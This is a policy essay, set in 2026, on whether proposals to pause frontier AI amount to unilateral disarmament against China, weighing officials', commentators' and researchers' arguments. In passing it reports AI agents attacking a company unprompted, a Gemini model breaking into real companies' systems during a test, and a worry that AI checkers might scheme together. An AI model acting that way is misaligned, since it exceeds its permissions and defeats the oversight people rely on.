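Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has made the most prominent recent call for an immediate pause. She wants to pause development of the most advanced models, construction of new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China (Popli 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, TIME, December 7). She also wants a joint congressional committee to oversee AI safety, modeled on the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946.

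Slotkin's pause is one-sided at least at the beginning, because it would start immediately, without waiting for China to agree to anything. It might become part of a mutual arrangement later, as Lifland hopes his would. Her proposal also includes a ban on chip sales, which is meant to slow China, whose labs are already short of computing power. To show that her plan would give China the lead, a critic would have to compare how much the pause slowed America with how much the loss of chips slowed China, and neither amount is obvious. Popli reports that Slotkin presents the whole package as a matter of national security.

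The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is more sweeping. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

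The Sanders–Casar bill is arguably one-sided, even if its supporters sincerely want other countries to follow, because an American law cannot stop training runs in China. For such a ban to be mutual, it would have to wait for a Chinese equivalent or lapse without one. Instructing the president to seek a treaty would not be enough, because American companies would have to obey the ban during negotiations.

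Data center moratoriums are one-sided too, but they work more slowly. Companies can keep training models in existing data centers, so the effect of a ban on new construction builds over years as rivals add capacity. The ban also affects more than training, because data centers run finished models for hospitals and offices. IFP makes this criticism of a recent proposal to ban AI data centers, saying it would slow AI research and also stop people from using new computing power to solve other problems. This objection would apply equally if China stopped building on the same day.

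### "Stop unilaterally, raise awareness"

In the fall of 2026, the argument over stopping alone moved from governments to companies and their employees. Alexander had complained that spring that critics were attacking a unilateral pause nobody wanted. He then wrote an essay against people who supported stopping unilaterally, calling their position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

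Scott Alexander defines a believer in SURA as someone who thinks that stopping is the only ethical course and has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). On this view, companies that take the dangers of AI seriously should stop regardless of what their rivals do, and employees who take them seriously should quit, even if they work on safety. A country that took them seriously, perhaps a future United States, should likewise ban or heavily restrict AI progress by itself, even if it expected China to carry on.

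Only the last of these demands concerns national restraint. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would be the first to benefit, and the United States would still have several companies at or near the front. One company's pause would let China win only if the other American labs also stopped, or if that company were so far ahead that no other American lab could replace it. Alexander's main worry is that careless American companies would win instead.

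Alexander bases his case on a distinction between Plan A, in which the world agrees to pause, and Plan C, which covers what to do if it doesn't. As Mowshowitz summarizes the argument, Alexander thinks Plan A is best but will probably fail, so many of the futures that go well depend on Plan C. Plan C needs careful people at leading companies. If they all quit or stop in the hope of making Plan A more likely, they leave AI development to others at the worst time.

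In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Plan C in more detail. Under this plan, the careful companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up.

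In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander's conclusions don't hold for better versions of a unilateral pause, and that Alexander admits deep in his essay that he doesn't address them. In Irving's version, one leading company announces that it has stopped training new frontier models and perhaps also stopped smaller-scale capabilities research. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and it resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to pause.

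One advantage of pausing alone is that a company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, without first negotiating a definition with everyone else. It could then adjust the definition as others joined. The company would fall somewhat behind, but it would keep selling its existing models and would not be committed to pausing forever.

Irving also sees a difficulty in his own proposal. Companies may accept an unconditional pause more readily than a conditional one, even though the conditional pause seems like the smaller commitment. A conditional pause obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and Irving argues that companies don't usually make large decisions on evidence like that. For example, a competitor that delays a training run by a month without giving a reason may be joining the pause, or it may be waiting for chips.

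Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that Plan A may fail and that somebody should prepare for that, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that asking companies to stop does much harm to those preparations. He concedes that extreme versions of SURA could harm them, but he expects, without being sure, that reasonable versions would help a little on balance. He also thinks that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that the obvious course is to stop and tell others to stop.

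Buterin objects to what happens when everyone reasons like Alexander. A Chinese lab could adopt Plan C word for word, with itself as the careful company. Buterin compares Plan C with an openly nationalistic plan from an American technology entrepreneur. The tone is very different, but he thinks both plans rest on the same argument, that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first. He prefers a rule that Alexander used to defend, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

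However, Buterin and Alexander are discussing slightly different things. Buterin describes SURA as advice that an employee who thinks their company is being reckless should quit, then explain why to the media and to governments. His version doesn't address whether the United States should ban AI while China races, so someone could accept it and still oppose a one-sided national pause.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander's first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most careful companies arrange among themselves. He rejects the idea that the better side should surrender if both options fail. He would like every country to sign a treaty giving up nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think any country should get rid of its own while its enemies keep theirs.

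This is the unilateral disarmament objection, which Alexander mocked other people for using in March. His positions are consistent because his Supporter in March proposed that China stop too, while SURA, as he defines it, asks people to stop whether or not anyone else does. It is less clear whether many people hold SURA in that form. Mowshowitz reports that Alexander sees a consensus for it among his own intellectual circle, but Irving's proposal includes a fallback plan, which Alexander's definition rules out.

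Ben Pace thinks the nuclear comparison is wrong and offers several others. In one, any use of more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone on Earth. One country is secretly building enough of them to threaten the world with extinction and seize power. A second country finds out and tries to stop it by rushing to do the same thing sooner. Pace asks whether a third country that broke up the first country's scheme should reward the second country or punish it too.

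The two analogies differ over whether the dangerous technology protects its owner. An ordinary nuclear arsenal protects a country by deterring attack, so a country that gives one up is exposed. A superintelligence that its makers can't control protects nobody, so it makes little difference which company built it. Readers will find Alexander's comparison apt if they think a careful company has a much better chance of keeping control, and will prefer Pace's if they think the chance is poor for every company.

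### Which proposals the objection fits

The unilateral disarmament objection is fair against a national pause that starts before China agrees to anything. It applies to the start of Slotkin's and Lifland's pauses, the part of SURA that covers countries, and probably the Sanders–Casar bill. It also applies to data center moratoriums and, less strongly, to Amodei's second step and his proposed legislation, which would slow American companies without stopping them.

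Even in these cases, "disarmament" is an exaggeration, because a country that stops training new models keeps its existing models, chips and engineers. It gives up time, and it loses its lead only if the pause lasts longer than the lead does. Under Lifland's plan, the length of the pause would depend on how soon Washington concluded that China was determined to race, and governments can argue about another country's intentions for a long time. A deadline for the talks would answer part of the objection.

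A critic can also question whether now is the right time to use up the lead. Three months of it used in early 2027 will not be available in 2028, when the models may be more dangerous and a pause may be more useful. Similarly, Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

None of this counts against PauseAI's treaty, the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, the MIRI draft or Amodei's third step, because every requirement they would place on America would also apply to China. It also doesn't count against the employees' letter, which doesn't yet call for anyone to slow down.

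## How have US officials answered calls to slow AI?

Most of the official replies date from September 2026. Amodei published his plan for pacing on September 12. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon backed it, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Within days the Speaker of the House, President Trump and Trump's former AI adviser had responded. Trump spoke about it again on September 26, just after a Washington summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

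The table puts eight statements through the four questions, with China as the rival.

| Statement (2026) | Responding to | Assumes China carries on? | Mentions an agreement? | Holds if China stops too? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary Bessent, April | An event on US–China cooperation | No | Only a "global standard" | Yes | Rejects mutual regulation itself |
| House Speaker Johnson, September 13 | A global slowdown | Yes | No | No | Conflation |
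| David Sacks, September 13 | Amodei's plan | No | Only among companies | Yes | None of the usual verdicts: he recommends slowing alone |
| Trump on winning, mid-September | Calls to regulate and slow AI | Probably | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trump on the "hoax", September 14 | The same calls | No | No | Yes | Rejects any slowdown, mutual or not |
| Johnson, September 15 | A moratorium | Yes | Yes | No | Fair reply to a one-sided proposal |
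| Trump on brakes, September 26 | Lawmakers and executives who want a slowdown | Yes | No | No | Conflation for some of them, fair for others |
| Trump on integrating, September 26 | Cooperation with China | No | Yes | Yes | Rejects cooperation itself |

These eight statements cannot show how common the conflation is, because they were chosen for their prominence and relevance to the argument. A different eight could make officials look more careful or less careful. Measuring how common the conflation is would require reviewing everything officials said on the subject over some period, including routine replies that nobody quoted.

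In late September, Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, presents this as part of the White House's insistence that American AI must accelerate without governments setting ground rules, though the quotation on its own could be read as a call to freeze AI.

### Johnson on a moratorium

On September 13, CNN's Jake Tapper pressed Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, about the AI executives' shared call for a global slowdown. Johnson said that the people calling for a slowdown were the ones pushing the frontier and that it was fine if they wanted to slow down, but that Congress should not rush into an emergency moratorium. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said, presumably meaning "overtake" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts AI Regulation Question*).

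Tapper had asked about the whole world, but Johnson answered about Congress, conflating a mutual slowdown with a unilateral one. If every country slowed down, China would too, so the danger Johnson described would not arise.

This is a mild case, though, because Johnson specified what he was rejecting. An act of Congress would bind American developers whatever China did, so his point about China is a fair objection to that kind of moratorium. He had reason to raise it, since Garekar reports that proposals to ban superintelligent AI were already circulating in Congress, although none had firm backing. A Fox News report, republished as *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), presents the interview only as a rejection of an emergency moratorium and doesn't mention that the question was about a global slowdown, so anyone who read only that account would have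 no reason to see a mistake.

Johnson may have dodged the question rather than misunderstood it. Murphy's headline describes him as punting, and he may have preferred to answer an easier question. Either way, viewers heard a question about everybody slowing down, followed by a warning about China getting ahead, and many of them probably took the warning as an answer.

Two days later Johnson made the same point to reporters. According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he said that a moratorium on AI development was out of the question "because then we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. But he seemed open to mutual commitments. He was sure that Trump and Xi would discuss AI at their coming meeting, and thought the two leaders should "keep tabs" and "make commitments" to each other.

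Johnson seems to have been rejecting a moratorium imposed by Congress while leaving room for something mutual, since someone who thinks that any restraint hands the race to China would not expect the two presidents to exchange commitments. The September 15 statement is therefore best read as a response to a one-sided proposal. It is hard to tell how much room he was leaving, because "commitments" could mean a cap on training runs or merely a promise to telephone after an accident. "Keep tabs" might mean that each country would check on the other, which would be verification, or just that they would stay in touch.

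Johnson did rule out a transnational agency to regulate AI. That objection would hold even if China had stopped, but it leaves room for an agreement run another way. The United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's missile sites without using an international agency, and two countries could do the same with data centers. Johnson also said he wanted independent auditors and transparency from developers, which is close to the first step of Amodei's plan, in which outside evaluators work inside the company.

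Johnson opposed a moratorium because China would take the lead, but on September 15 he said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the leading American labs all chose to slow down, China would gain as much ground as if Congress had ordered them to.

Johnson could reply that a company can restart training in a day, while Congress might take months to repeal a law, or that only one or two labs would really slow down. Both replies have some force, but they are objections to a moratorium that is rigid or covers everyone, and a law that lapsed automatically if China kept training would address the first. Murphy reports that Johnson also opposed regulation because it could "smother American innovation". This may explain the two positions better, since someone who mainly distrusts government rules can oppose a compulsory slowdown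 and accept a voluntary one without worrying about China.

### Sacks on permission

David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. His September 13 reply to Amodei went further than Johnson's. Sacks wrote that he supported a decision to slow down if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough. He added, "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

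Sacks responded to a proposal that everyone slow down by recommending slowing down alone. He doesn't mention China here, so this isn't a hawkish objection. His response is closer to the reverse of the usual conflation of mutual restraint with unilateral restraint.

Sacks was right that a company can act alone, and Anthropic could have stopped training at any time. But Amodei had already said that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough. Anthropic cannot slow down OpenAI, Google or a lab in Beijing by itself, so its managers face a small version of the problem that Washington faces with China. Anthropic needed nobody's consent to delay its next pretraining run in November, but by Lifland's estimate the delay put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

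According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks also told the companies that in return they could not have an exemption from antitrust law or an approval process to replace product liability. He said they wanted the exemption "so you can form a cartel". He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

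The word "agree" is awkward for him. If he meant that each company should decide separately, antitrust law is no obstacle, but neither company would know what the other will do. If he meant that they should agree with each other, they would be competitors jointly limiting what they make, which is the kind of deal antitrust law exists to stop. It is reasonable to worry about a cartel, since a pact among the biggest labs could also protect them from smaller rivals, but a government with that worry could supervise the pact or write the limits itself. Forbidding the companies to coordinate and then advising them to agree gives them no usable way to slow down together.

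Sacks offered product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause, instead of coordination. He told the labs that they would face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and that their wish to slow down was therefore not purely altruistic. A lab that expects to pay for a disaster has reason to test more and release later. But this incentive weakens as the disaster gets bigger, because no company can pay out more than it owns. Courts also act only after the damage has happened, which is late for the events that worry Amodei most, such as a swarm of agents taking over much of the internet.

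Liability is also a form of one-sided restraint. American courts can slow American labs, but they have little power over a training run in China. An official who opposes a moratorium because slowing American labs would let China win ought to oppose lawsuits, Sacks's remedy, for the same reason. Constantin points out that Europe has made a similar choice, and that from December 9 its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove the maker was careless. A Chinese company that sells software in Europe would presumably have to follow those rules, but they wouldn't limit what it trains at home.

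Some of Sacks's objections don't depend on competition with China, so they would also apply to a mutual agreement. He called Amodei's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that hold back newer ones. He also questioned the independence of METR, one of the outside organizations that Amodei wants to check on Anthropic. Both objections deserve an answer, because a treaty with high compliance costs could entrench the largest companies in both countries, and a treaty that relied on inspectors who weren't independent would be worth little.

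### Trump on winning and on the "hoax"

During a trip to Ireland the same week, Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

It isn't clear what "wins" means in the claim that whoever wins AI wins everything. If AI is like most industries, being ahead is profitable, but nobody wins permanently. The claim makes more sense if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate every other. But Katzke and Futerman's case against racing starts from that same assumption, so someone can accept the claim and still want both sides to stop.

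Wanting to stay ahead doesn't settle the matter either, because the United States would still have the better models if both countries stopped training on the same day. An official could argue that the American lead would grow if the race continued, since the United States has far more chips, and that a mutual pause would prevent that. This would be a proper objection to a mutual agreement, but Trump didn't make it in Ireland, and it isn't part of "Whoever wins AI, wins". His line could be used equally well against a one-sided pause or a mutual one, so the verdict in the table is "unclear".

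Trump was clearer on September 14, in a live phone call to a conference where Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was speaking. He said of the executives' warnings, "It's a hoax," and added that robots were not going to take over the world. Sacks was milder, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic."

Of the official replies, the claim that the danger isn't real applies most plainly to a mutual agreement. If that claim is right, slowing down wastes time whether one country does it or both do, and an agreement would be a bad bargain even if China kept it perfectly. People who favor an agreement have to answer the claim with evidence about AI, because pointing out that China would stop too doesn't address it.

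The evidence is against Trump's claim that there is nothing to worry about. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being told to. His administration had already acted on a similar fear. In June, Garekar notes, it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because their cybersecurity safeguards might be circumvented. It used export control law because no law specific to AI safety was available. The ban affected the use of finished models and not the training of new ones, but the government imposed it on an American company without waiting for China to restrain a Chinese one. This suggests that the White House considers some AI risks serious enough to justify acting alone, though none of it proves that AI could take over the world.

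Trump and Sacks also disagree about why the executives want rules. Trump asked on social media when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as if the request showed poor judgment. Sacks thinks the rules would help those same companies by holding back newer rivals. The same rules can't both ruin the companies and help them. If Trump is right that they could bankrupt the companies, the request looks more sincere, since few executives would ruin their own companies to keep a hoax going.

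Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". A US president can order an American company to withdraw a model, as happened in June, but he would need Beijing's help to get a dangerous Chinese model withdrawn.

### Objections to working with China at all

Before September, few American politicians had made a mutual proposal for officials to answer. In April 2026, Sanders held an event at the Capitol with AI scientists from the US and China, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* describes him as then the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the risk. "We need to cooperate. We need dialogue," Sanders said. The scientists argued that racing China to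 build superintelligence was suicidal, and Krueger estimated that AI labs could build it within five years at their current pace.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, criticized Sanders in a post before the event for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

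Bessent objected to who would make the rules, and that objection would hold even if China had already stopped training. He was therefore rejecting mutual regulation itself, and he identified a real drawback, because any treaty gives the other side some say over what Americans may do. He did not accuse Sanders of unilateral disarmament, though he could have done so with some justification. A month earlier, Sanders had announced a bill for a moratorium on data centers, which would have bound only builders in the United States.

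Bessent's argument is weak. A treaty would also give Americans some say over what China may do, which they don't have now. If the two countries wrote a standard together, China would not be the one setting it. If Beijing adopted Bessent's principle, each government would insist on writing the rules for both, and there would be no global standard. Bessent was also responding to who had been invited, before any of the guests had spoken. He may have had better objections to what they later proposed.

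By September, proposals for mutual restraint were easier to find. The Center for American Progress urged the two governments to use that month's dialogue to share their worries about losing control of AI models and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development. It warned against expecting a treaty from the meeting. At the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres called on world leaders to adopt guardrails. The summit produced no breakthrough on AI, and Trump said of the subject afterward, "We didn't spend that much time talking about it."

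Trump made that comment to reporters around the time he left the White House on September 26, according to an Al Jazeera report republished as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The report also includes two of his objections to slowing AI, which need to be assessed separately. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that the people who wanted brakes were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot".

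"Our progress" is accurate for a bill that would bind only American developers, such as the one Sanders and Casar introduced that month. It is wrong for Guterres, who was addressing every government, and only partly right for Amodei, whose plan includes limits among companies in democracies but also talks with China. By grouping them all as "they", Trump treated people who wanted everyone to slow down as if they wanted only the United States to do so. He also made an accusation about their motives without supporting it.

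He also objected to cooperation. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, adding that a country in the lead doesn't open its work up to the other side. He recognized that China might take part, and he objected to its doing so.

However, "integrate" may refer to pooling research or sharing models rather than to mutual restraint. Two countries can agree to cap their training runs without sharing research, models, chips or engineers. If Trump meant only that American labs shouldn't share their technology with Chinese ones, many supporters of a treaty would agree with him.

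The remark about opening up is more directly relevant to an agreement because of inspections. Chinese inspectors in an American data center might learn something useful about how the leading labs work, and the country that is ahead has more to lose from this. Supporters of mutual restraint should say what the inspectors would be allowed to see. Counting chips or measuring power use reveals much less than reading code. The size of the American lead also matters. "By a lot" is right for data centers and spending, and probably for hacking, but it is a stretch for general ability, where Raschka estimates the lead at about three months.

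None of the eight statements mentions the possibility that China would sign an agreement and then keep training in secret. This is surprising, because cheating is the most obvious way China could win despite a mutual agreement, and readers of Alexander's dialogue raised it immediately. Officials may think it too obvious to state, or they may not have considered an agreement closely enough to ask how it would fail.

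Trump, at least, doesn't need the unilateral disarmament objection to reject a mutual slowdown. If AI poses little danger and the United States is far ahead, racing brings only benefits, and he should refuse a mutual slowdown even if China would keep every promise. This is the deadlock game, and it gives him a coherent reason to reject an agreement. But that reason depends on the danger being small, and his administration has not been consistent about that. On September 25, the day before he compared fears about AI to other "hoaxes", the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

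## How have commentators and industry figures argued against a slowdown?

American officials who rejected a slowdown in 2026 said little about how an agreement with China might fail. Some critics outside government have considered this more carefully. Others assume that China will keep developing AI whatever happens, and a few make arguments that hardly depend on China.

### "China is going to win"

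The claim that America must hurry because China won't wait is older than the current proposals. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. He recommended Ronald Reagan's strategy toward the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose." Andreessen gave reasons to fear what China's government would do with AI, but he assumed that China would keep racing and did not consider whether it might accept a limit that also bound the United States. Reagan is an awkward model for this strategy because in 1987 he signed a treaty under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites.

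Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, similarly told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race." According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), he was frustrated by calls for regulation in the United States, where individual states were considering new rules. Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* reports that he also pointed to China's cheaper energy.

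Huang was objecting to one-sided restrictions. A law passed in New York or California doesn't slow down Chinese labs, so he was right to assume that China would carry on. His objection wouldn't apply to a treaty that imposed the same rules on Chinese labs, but he wasn't discussing one.

Huang's most important premise was that state rules would slow American companies enough to cost them the lead, but he gave no evidence for it. Cheap electricity would help China even if no state passed any rules. Within hours Nvidia released a softer statement, in which Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI." Any delay would be serious if the gap were that small, but he gave no evidence for this claim either.

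### Huang's case without China

By September 2026, Huang was arguing against a slowdown on other grounds. On September 15, Amodei made his case for pacing in a keynote at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce. Later in the same keynote, Huang told the audience, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

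CBS News asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang whether AI progress should slow down, and whether slowing down might hurt America's position against China. He argued for speed without relying on competition with China, saying, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," according to the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

Taken literally, that answer would be the same if China stopped tomorrow, so it is an objection to a mutual slowdown as well as a one-sided one. It isn't hawkish, and it depends on the premise that AI poses very little danger. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that Huang called predictions of human extinction within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he put the risk of AI ending the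 world by 2030 at zero.

Zero is a very confident estimate for an event that many of the people building the technology worry about, and Huang seems to have asserted it more than argued for it. Weeks earlier, in August, he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. He can hold both views, since a company could lose control of a model without the world ending. But he had accepted that slowing down is sometimes sensible, so his disagreement with supporters of a slowdown is about when to do it.

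Huang added a safety caveat, saying that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready. That rule would not have prevented the incidents that alarmed people that summer. The Free Press Journal recalls that Google's Gemini unexpectedly gained access to the internet during a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of three real companies. Google said the model stopped each time it recognized that the systems were real, but the danger still arose during testing, which a rule about shipping does not cover.

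Huang also has a financial interest in the answer, because AI companies that train fewer models need fewer of his company's chips. He could still be right, but his interest is a reason to want an argument that the risk is zero, rather than just his word.

### What Huang told Congress

Jensen Huang wrote that "America must win the global AI competition" in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony for a December Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls and the smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China. The line resembles the hawkish objection, but the statement doesn't mention a slowdown or an agreement between the United States and China, so using it against a treaty would require further argument.

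Huang may also not mean by "win" what a hawk would mean. The first principle in his statement is that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. Two days earlier, he had argued against tighter controls on chip exports in a statement to House committees (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). So for Huang, part of winning is selling chips abroad. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told him that the race "is not simply about market share" and that "Sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott was opening an inquiry into smuggling, so he wasn't replying to a proposed slowdown either.

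In July, Huang rejected the idea of "a race with an endpoint", telling Axios in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that people would go on using AI forever. This undercuts the fear that a pause would be fatal, because if the race has no end, a country that loses three months can try to make up the time later.

### What if only the careful companies stop?

Nicholas Decker, who writes the blog Homo Economicus, argues against a proposal that really is one-sided. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, joins Alexander in opposing SURA, the demand that AI companies stop whatever their rivals do. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, and Decker promises that his views are independent of the sponsorship.)

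Decker thinks AI companies can reduce the danger by taking expensive precautions, such as monitoring their models more closely during training or delaying when something looks risky. To afford this, a company needs a lead over its competitors and some market power. Decker argues that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up, and companies would end up taking more risks.

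Decker doesn't mention China, and his argument doesn't depend on it. SURA calls for a company to stop even if the others continue, so he can reasonably assume that they will. His argument would fail against a pause that every company joined, since the leaders would keep their lead. It is also weaker against Irving's version of a unilateral pause, in which the company resumes training if no other company pauses.

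Decker's argument depends on the leading companies using their lead to work on safety. He explains why they could do this, but mostly assumes that their convictions would lead them to do it. Their record is mixed, since Anthropic delayed a pretraining run for safety reasons, but agents belonging to OpenAI, another leader, attacked Hugging Face.

Decker raises other objections that would apply to a worldwide pause. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years, so he thinks a pause now would waste the lead of the more careful companies. He argues that an AI that destroyed humanity would not survive, because there are far too few capable robots to keep things running without people. He also doubts that AI will suddenly improve itself beyond anyone's control, because each new generation of models has taken far more computing power than the last.

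These arguments have merit, but they don't cover the dangers Decker considers most realistic. He says hackers or AI agents might convince the great powers that they are at war with each other, or people might use AI to make bioweapons. Neither would require an AI that can survive without us or improve overnight. Decker thinks both are unlikely but doesn't explain why.

He also argues that a pause would really be a permanent stop, because nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has been solved. If people use one AI to check another, they can't prove that the two aren't scheming together. This is a good objection to a pause that lasts until researchers have proof of safety, but a poor one to a pause with a fixed length or a lower standard of evidence. Decker himself accepts a lower standard for language. He borrows the philosopher W.V.O. Quine's example of a visitor who hears islanders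 say "Gavagai" when they see a rabbit. The visitor can never prove that the word means "rabbit", yet people manage to communicate. Decker concludes that we must be content with communication being "solved enough", and governments could apply the same standard to alignment when deciding whether to end a pause.

### China would sign and then cheat

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defense think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, object to mutual agreements directly. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reason roughly as follows:

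1. The United States and China want different world orders, and AI gives each more power to shape the world as it likes. Both will undermine any rule that seriously limits them.
2. American law would make American companies obey a treaty. In China, the Communist Party would see to it that companies did not.
3. China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up.
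4. Inspectors could not verify compliance, because AI has many uses and the things that matter most are hard to inspect or cap.
5. The United States should therefore deny China the means to build advanced AI, and develop its own as quickly as possible.

Together, the second, third and fourth steps form a bridging claim, a premise that makes an objection to one-sided restraint also apply to a mutual agreement. If they are right, a treaty that formally bound both countries would in practice bind only America. "If we stop, China wins" leaves out this claim, and Dodge and Hochberg deserve credit for stating it.

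Dodge and Hochberg were responding mainly to China's proposals. In July 2025, Beijing published an action plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. They describe the plan as a familiar mixture of cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, and fear a repeat of Atoms for Peace, the program President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share nuclear technology for civilian use. Some of that technology ended up in weapons programs. Their warning about sharing technology is sensible, but it applies less to a treaty like the MIRI draft, which would cap training runs and wouldn't require either side to give the other its models.

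Their most original claim is that enforcement would be unequal. They say China has repeatedly taken the benefits of trade agreements and used state power to stop other countries from holding it to its obligations, and they cite the decline of the American telecom equipment industry as an example. The legal systems do differ. An American company that broke a treaty might face prosecutors and a hostile press, while a Chinese company that broke one on the party's orders would probably face neither.

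But this explains only how China could ignore a treaty, and a party strong enough to order a lab to ignore one could also order it to obey. Which order it would give depends on what Beijing wants, and Dodge and Hochberg mostly just assert that Beijing "intends to cheat". Their closest thing to current evidence is Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool to try to spy on about 30 targets and got into roughly four. That is a reason to be wary of China, but it is weaker evidence about whether China would keep an arms agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other while they negotiated theirs.

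American law would restrict American companies only until a Chinese breach released them. Under unequal enforcement, the United States would therefore lose the time between when China starts cheating and when the United States responds. How long that is depends on whether anyone can detect the cheating.

Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples suggest that detection may not be the hardest part. The other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. Versailles is an odd precedent for a mutual agreement, since it disarmed Germany without placing similar limits on the victors. Even so, a hawk could take the example further than Dodge and Hochberg do. If inspectors found a secret Chinese training run two years into a pause, a president who had promised voters safety from AI might not order the labs to start again that week on evidence that Beijing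 disputed. An agreement could therefore fail even with excellent inspectors.

China's lag behind the United States does little by itself to support the case against a slowdown. It gives Beijing a motive to sign an agreement and cheat, but also, as Alexander's Supporter argues, a motive to sign one and keep it if the alternative is losing the race. The gap supports Dodge and Hochberg's argument only if Beijing intends to cheat.

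### Can inspectors check AI?

On verification, Dodge and Hochberg point out that people can use the same model for legal work, phishing and protein design on a single day without changing anything an inspector could count. This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans particular uses of AI. However, most proposals for a mutual slowdown would limit training, and how people use a finished model doesn't show whether a data center is training a new one. Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. That is plausible for weights and talent, but the claim about computing needs an argument, because leading models take an enormous number of chips and a great deal of electricity, and the MIRI draft relies on tracking those chips.

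Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of their paper that contains this passage, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them. They edited the section, and Claude's role in writing it doesn't make the argument weaker. But much of their case depends on verification, which gets only a few sentences in that section and one more near the end of the paper.

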